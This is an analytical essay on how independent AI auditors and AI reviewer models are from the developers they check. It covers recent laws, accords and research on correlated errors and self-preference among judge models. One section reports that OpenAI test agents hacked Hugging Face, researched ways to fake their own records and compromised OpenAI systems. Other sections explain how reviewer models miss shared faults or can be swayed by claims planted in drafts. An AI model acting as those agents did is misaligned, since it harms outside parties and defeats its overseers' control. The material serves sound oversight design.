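Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before they audit the AI controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The text reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Ordinary audit fees alone do not disqualify an auditor.

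More specific rules supplement that general test. Auditors may not review systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run. They may not assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the developer in the past 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the developer during the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them start the next day, as long as the job talks began after the audit ended. Dropping the 12-month ban matters because the hope of a well-paid job can influence an auditor even before any job talks begin.

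The table treats a developer's controlling owner as the settlor and tests five possible auditors.

| Possible auditor | Section 672(c) | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's sister, with no money at stake | Fails | Passes the financial interest clause | Probably fails the general test |
| A firm in which the developer owns 2% | Passes | Fails | Probably fails the general test |
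| A firm that designed the safety controls | Passes | No express rule | Fails |
| A firm that earns 80% of its income from auditing the developer | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| An auditor who takes a job with the developer a week after the report | Passes | No express rule | Passes if the talks began after the audit |

Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so the accounting profession's rule against reviewing one's own work could apply to them. In California, licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's code, so the AB 1405 column mostly describes specialist AI firms. Of the five candidates, the firm that depends on one client comes closest to complying, and it probably passes all three tests.

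Under AB 1405, a state official can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules, after written notice and a chance to correct the violation. An auditor's employees can also report the auditor without retaliation. These provisions protect the public against bad auditors, but they don't protect a good auditor whose client leaves because of an unwelcome report.

Some opponents of the bill doubted that the state could judge auditors. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, called an earlier draft premature because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he thought businesses could not work without. The final text partly addresses Bennett's objection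 because it now contains rules on independence and competence, but it points auditors to industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

SB 813 creates a smaller group of approved bodies called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write the approval criteria and the procedures for suspending an approval. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The company may pay market rates for the assessment, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

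That phrase does not mention financial dependence. A separate criterion covers whether the organisation manages conflicts of interest so that money does not affect its judgment, which leaves the agency to decide how much income from one client is too much. The organisations must report changes in their funding every year, so the agency will at least have the figures. Engineers from AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise the agency.

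Nobody has to use an approved organisation. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described the framework as voluntary and flexible. Developers do have a reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit as relevant evidence. That could lead more developers to commission audits, but they would be paying for a favourable report to show a judge.

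### The European code

In the EU, developers can choose whether to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires outside evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. A developer that signs must have qualified outsiders check each model for systemic risk, unless it has already shown that the model is comparably safe or a reasonable search finds nobody to do the work. The qualifications in the summary concern technical expertise, security and confidentiality. They don't cover relationships, which section 672(c) addresses without considering ability.

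The exception for failed searches is realistic, because few organisations can do this work. But the developer conducts the search and sets the terms. If it offers little time and requires strict confidentiality, the best evaluators may decline, and the developer could then use their refusal to claim the exception.

The code has stricter standards for access. Under these, evaluators should get access to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. In practice, developers often give outside evaluators much less access.

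### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to receive the reports, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

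The word "independent" appears in two of the four commitments, but the accord does not define it. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of audit, objected that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, and thinks a firm that helped design the controls deserves scrutiny. Her firm would gain from stricter accreditation, but her objection is right about the accord's wording, which would let a developer appoint any of the five auditors in the table.

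Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" because every major American lab had accepted several layers of review. At Meta, however, two of those layers ultimately answer to him. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the board, and Zuckerberg can replace the directors on that committee because he holds most of the votes at the company.

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can notice things that short visits may miss because nobody thought to ask about them. But embedding also carries risks, because the developer supplies the evaluator's colleagues, building pass and computer account, and could end the work by cancelling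 the pass. A contract could prevent that, for example by requiring the developer to first give its reasons to the evaluator's employer and a regulator.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the study in unusual detail.

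OpenAI set the period of the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as July 7 to 13, when nearly all the transcripts were dated. Greenblatt's (2026) summary listed what the investigation left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. The investigation also did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

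Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. They could not query the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. One of those models had played a small part in the attack, which is a problem with using AI systems as overseers.

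OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

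Refusing a fee did not bring *F*, the income at risk in the compliance model, to zero, because METR still had future access to lose. A footnote explains that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few trustees would admit as much about a settlor, and readers learn more from the admission than they would from a bare claim of independence.

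Readers on the online forum LessWrong argued about the terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One praised the investigators but thought the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite them back. That reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first data was inadequate. A third thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

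The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, but the evidence does not suggest that it used that power to hide the main findings. The published report describes about 700 agents attacking another company and researching ways to fake their own records. The investigators also state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The restriction on scope was probably worse for the public than the redactions, because readers can see that a passage is missing but cannot know what the investigators would have found in the weeks they were not asked about.

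On the same day, OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Someone who reads only OpenAI's report could easily assume that METR had confirmed it.

METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). These could include retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Only the developer can run this experiment, so outside investigators would need a right to request it.

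### Bodies that choose the directors

Auditors can report a problem but, unlike directors, cannot stop a release. The closest match to Ruth's removal power is therefore the power to appoint and remove directors, much of which Anthropic and OpenAI have each given to a separate body.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a trust, set up to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, a number due to rise to a majority over time. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

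That last rule solves the problem with Orr, since the company cannot dismiss a trustee who annoys it. The trust's weak point is that a large enough majority of the other stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' agreement, which most changes to the trust require. Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority in its 2023 description. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, argued in 2024 that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust had any real power.

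Anthropic defended the arrangement as an experiment that needed a way out if it went wrong. This is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody. Whether the way out destroys the trust's independence depends on the missing threshold and on who owns the shares. If the founders and two large investors could reach the threshold together, they would be in the position of a settlor who can replace the protector. If they also needed the support of thousands of employees and several rival investors, a threat to use the power would be far less believable.

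OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its own board elects its members. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to be satisfied first. Delaware's conditions included:

- directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions;
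- a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board;
- within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not also be company directors;
- the company must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes in its governance.

The third condition shows how little separated the two boards. Nearly all the same people sat on both, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been voting on whether to dismiss themselves. Two outsiders can object and alert the attorney general, but they cannot outvote the rest. The attorneys general are the most independent part of the arrangement, since voters choose them and neither board can replace them. But they have many other charities to supervise and no staff inside the company.

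OpenAI's earlier history shows that a removal power can fail in practice even when its holder is independent. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the employees threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had full legal control, but practical control lay with the employees and the investor that had offered them jobs.

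### What independence would require

The arrangements leave the same gaps in different places, and some of them already contain a clause that would close a gap elsewhere.

- **Selection.** A developer should not have a free choice of auditor. SB 813 will produce a list of approved bodies, and a state could assign one at random, as the experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors did.
- **Dismissal.** An auditor should serve for several years. A developer that ends the appointment early should have to send its reasons to a regulator, with the auditor's reply.
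- **Access and scope.** The overseer should be able to widen the inquiry when the evidence points outside it, and should publish any request that the developer refuses. AB 1405 already requires auditors to report gaps in their access.
- **Publication.** The overseer, and not the developer, should certify whether the redactions matter, as METR and Redwood did. A regulator should be entitled to the full report.
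- **Later employment.** California's dropped 12-month bar should come back, and it should cover embedded evaluators too.
- **Amendment.** Anyone who can change an overseer's powers without consent should count as holding the removal power. The thresholds for doing so should be public.

A common fund for paying auditors would work better than a cap on the share of an auditor's income, including free computing, that comes from one developer. Developers would pay into the fund in proportion to their size, and the regulator would pay the auditors, so no single developer could cut off an auditor's income. With a cap, if six developers of equal size made up the whole market, a specialist firm that audited all six would still get about 17% of its income from each, so a 10% limit would exclude every specialist.

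Developers would probably refuse some of these terms if they were free to, and METR's footnote shows that overseers already worry about this. A voluntary investigation on OpenAI's terms is better than none, provided the investigators publish the terms. For incidents as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, the law should decide when outsiders investigate, and the developer should not choose who they are.

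## Independence when the overseer is an AI system

An overseer can be an AI system, as when METR used OpenAI's models to study the attack on Hugging Face. The system's owner can copy, edit or delete it. The questions about Ruth's bank still apply, but some of the answers change.

### How one AI system checks another

The reviewer is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to instructions. Someone gives it the work to check, instructions on how to check it and perhaps some records. It returns a score, a choice between two answers, a yes or no, or a list of faults. A person may then act on the verdict, or it may take effect automatically, for example by blocking a payment or becoming training data for the model under review.

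Suppose Ruth's bank uses one model to draft its decisions on requests for money and another to check each draft against the trust instrument. The drafting model misreads a clause and rejects Nina's request for money for her nursing degree. The second model helps Nina only if it catches the mistake, but the bank picked that model, wrote its instructions and decides which documents it receives. An AI developer that uses one of its models to check another has the same control over the checking model, and it also built both models.

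### What could count as related

A list like the one in section 672(c) could cover a reviewer that is the same model as the one under review, comes from the same developer, or was built from the same base model (a general model that developers adapt into products). It could also cover a reviewer trained on the same data, or one whose instructions the reviewed party wrote.

An AI overseer's independence also depends on its instructions, which can undo any amount of separation elsewhere. If a bank tells a rival company's model to approve every draft unless the error is obvious, the model will let more errors through than if the bank had asked it to report every doubt. Knowing which company made the model would not reveal this difference.

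Overlap in training data is harder to judge. In 2025, researchers prompted one model to be obsessed with cats while it wrote sequences of numbers, then trained another model on the numbers. The second model sometimes came to prefer cats too, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to a model. If that is right, ordinary overlap in training data may not pass on traits in this way, though it could still leave two models ignorant of the same things.

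### Where the comparison with section 672(c) fails

Section 672(c) identifies people who are likely to obey the settlor. This compliance model is no more useful for an AI reviewer than it was for Ruth's oldest friend, because the reviewer has no fees to lose and its verdict depends on its training and instructions. Two AI models can also make the same mistake without favouring anyone, just as two doctors from the same medical school might both miss a disease they were never taught about. A list of relatives doesn't address that kind of failure. There is also no AI equivalent of the adverse party, since an AI model owns nothing that a wrong payment could reduce.

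An AI reviewer is also far easier to replace than a trustee. Ruth had to move $5 million to a new bank each time she wanted a different trustee. The bank can replace its reviewer by editing a setting, rewriting a sentence of the instructions or retraining the model. If one version in ten would approve a particular faulty draft, the bank has an 88% chance of finding one that does in twenty tries, and more than 99% in fifty. It could run all fifty on the same draft in minutes and keep one that approved, and Nina would receive no complaints from the rejected versions. A cap on replacements would therefore have to count every change to the instructions, the settings and the model.

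Models are easier to regulate than people in one respect, though. A model can work through a thousand test cases before anyone appoints it, whereas Ruth's brother has no record until he serves as trustee. Anyone who claims that two models are independent can therefore be asked to show it by testing them.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer is useful only for faults that the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *p*. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it with probability *p*². Any excess over *p*² comes from shared error, and the excess can be at most *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation between their misses, ρ, is the actual excess as a share of that maximum, so

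P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 0.1), the share that both miss is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. Once the first reviewer has missed a fault, the chance that the second also misses it is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which rises from 10% to 55%. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches no fault that the first missed.

A similar formula applies to panels. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) uncorrelated reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 uncorrelated ones, and adding more reviewers cannot raise that number above 2.

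### How often models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine models, working without an answer key, judged the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions. The researchers also posed the questions in multiple-choice form, which let them check the answers themselves and measure how alike the models were.

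Their measure compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. For two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time, the figure expected by chance is 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, they score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this simple version equals ρ. The researchers refined it by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including each model's confidence.

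All nine AI judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Meta model's 67% of the time, although the Meta model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study did not establish why marks rose with similarity, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

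Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

A shared developer or base architecture raised the agreement between models, but on Helm accuracy had a larger effect. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. A rule that barred only reviewers from the same developer would leave most of the accuracy effect in place.

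Judging an AI overseer's independence would also depend on companies disclosing their links. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Nikhil Garg, who worked on that study, later co-wrote *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that models may seem related just because some questions are hard for all of them. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess correlation in both 2025 studies disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model shares a blind spot, the affected questions look hard and the adjustment hides the blind spot. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone,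 the models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation emerged only when other companies' models were added. They could not determine whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were simply hard.

Two later experiments measured difficulty without relying on the models being tested, and both found that most of the correlation remained after accounting for it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, so their disagreement showed which were hard. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what unrelated judges would have achieved, or 13.5% on a finer measure.

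The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 judges with unrelated errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives some reasons why agreement can mislead, including memorised shortcuts and a preference for options in a certain position. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six unrelated judges on the same kinds of question, though he simulated the panels by drawing answers from the pool.

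Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 judges with unrelated errors. The difficulty of the pairs, measured by weaker models' results, did not explain the correlation. On a set of safety questions, the three models' accuracy averaged 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

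The table applies these correlations to two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults. The researchers measured errors of every kind on short questions, so the figures are only a rough guide to missed faults in longer work.

| Pair of reviewers | ρ | Both miss the fault | Second misses it when the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% | 16% |
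| Average pair among nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Average pair of the three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% | 60% |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

The dispute over difficulty affects what Nina should ask for. She is equally badly off whether both reviewers miss a fault because it is hard to see or because they had similar training, but a different model would help only if the cause is similar training. If the fault is hard to see, she would need a more capable reviewer or better evidence.

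Some results go against the general trend. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models on commonsense traps. The five pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least similar to those of the other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated quantities, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they make different errors.

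A low average correlation between judges' votes does not prove that a panel is safe either. Hossain and colleagues altered a set of answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together more often. The panel's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of how many unrelated judges the ten were worth rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

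### Models that favour their own answers

Another problem is that a model may prefer its own work when it acts as reviewer. Early tests of this were unconvincing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that is better than its rivals should prefer its own answers, so a high rate of self-preference can reflect good judgment.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids that objection by using only wrong answers. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then checked every wrong answer from all six. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard its errors were to spot. Each of the six was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others'.

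Another design keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also about medicine, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and removing the scoring guide made no difference. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers, so using another model from the same family as the judge would not have solved the problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a weaker version of this family effect among models that judge text about images. In nine of twelve pairings within the Qwen family, the judge favoured the other Qwen model.

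Hiding names may have so little effect because a model can respond to its own style without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own output more when they identified it as theirs. Some bias remained when the texts being compared were equally familiar to the judge.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate science, to measure how much more accurate answers are after a reviewer model has filtered them. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its reviewer approves are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers, somewhat larger when they reviewed other models from the same family, and largest when they reviewed models from other families. Models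 that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their family. A developer that upgrades its model and then has the new version check its own answers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own advanced mathematics, but self-preference probably wasn't the cause. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's work, which suggests that Gemini's mistakes were hard to find.

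### What an independent AI reviewer would need

An AI reviewer should have a different developer and a different base model from the system it checks. Leading models from rival companies still share many errors, so different origins should create only an initial presumption of independence. The final judgment should depend on measurements of how many errors the two systems share.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether a reviewer from another developer catches more errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain could have come from using a better reviewer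 instead of a different one. Song is the only author and discarded one batch of results because it may not have been genuine model output.

**Appointment by the person protected.** Nina, or someone who represents her children, should choose the reviewer and be the only person who can replace it. When the reviewer oversees an AI developer, this power could go to a regulator, or to an auditor whom the developer cannot dismiss. Any change to the model, its settings or its instructions should count as a replacement and need the appointer's consent. This is practical because a digital fingerprint of the files would reveal an unauthorised change.

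The bank may explain its policies to the reviewer, but it should not be able to alter the reviewer's instructions, including how strict to be. The reviewer also reads the draft under review as text, so a sentence in it such as "the trust department has already confirmed this" could influence the verdict. The instructions should require the reviewer to check such claims.

**Its own access to records.** If the bank sends only a summary of Nina's request, even an unrelated model will repeat the summary's mistakes. Ruth could control a trustee through selected information in much the same way. A reviewer that can look things up is useful even if it is the same model as the writer. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons, including that the reviewer can compare competing drafts, concentrate on one claim at a time and consult the source for that claim. Merely starting a new session may not be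 enough. In Song's test, it raised the same model's score from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The score combines how many real faults a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct.)

The reviewer should probably form its view before it sees the first model's conclusion. In a small pilot that Song describes, reviewers who could see earlier verdicts merely confirmed them, though the work has not been peer reviewed.

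**Testing on known faults.** Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to check each pairing of a judge model with the model it judges. For Nina's reviewer, someone other than the bank would plant faults in sample drafts and count how many get through. The test should count the faults each model misses and the faults both miss. If two reviewers each miss 10% of 150 planted faults, the expected number of shared misses is one or two when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and about eight when ρ = 0.5, a difference large enough to notice.

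The tester should keep the planted faults secret from the bank and repeat the test whenever the model or the kind of work changes. But people can plant only the faults they think of, so a reviewer could pass every test and still miss the unusual clause in Ruth's trust.

### Cost, privacy and weaker reviewers

Every extra reviewer adds a charge, and every test needs people who know the right answers. Two reviewers with different weaknesses are likely to be better value than a large panel. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did, so the extra four added little. The tests cost the same whether a reviewer serves one trust or ten thousand, so an outside body could test a reviewer once for many families. But if all those families then used the same reviewer, one blind spot would affect every trust.

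Privacy is a more serious problem. Nina's file might contain medical records and bank statements, and she may not want another technology company to receive them. An AI developer has similar concerns about its trade secrets. The bank could remove sensitive details before sending the file, but then it would again be choosing what the reviewer sees. It would be better to run an open-weight model on a computer that Nina's representative controls. If the files cannot leave the bank, the model could run there, and the representative could keep a fingerprint of the model to check whether anyone has altered it.

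Open-weight models are often weaker, which leads to the remaining objection. Hossain and colleagues found that a leading model and a small open-weight one have an error correlation of only about 0.07. If the reviewers miss faults at different rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding a second that also misses 10%, with ρ = 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% undetected. Adding one that misses 40%, with ρ = 0.07, leaves about 5.0%. In this example, the weaker but less correlated reviewer is the slightly better addition, provided either reviewer can send a draft to a person.

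That condition matters because weak reviewers also raise false alarms. If one wrongly flags a fifth of sound drafts, staff must check 200 needless warnings for every thousand sound drafts, and they may start to ignore the warnings. Letting the reviewers vote would avoid this, but weak models could then outvote a strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a panel of eleven that included weaker ones. On the safety questions, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

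A reviewer can also be too weak to help. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' mathematics. Song's lightweight outside reviewer did no better than the original model reviewing itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark right answers wrong on questions they would have got wrong. Nina should therefore set a minimum catch rate on planted faults before she considers how different a reviewer is from the drafting model, and raise that minimum as the drafting model improves.
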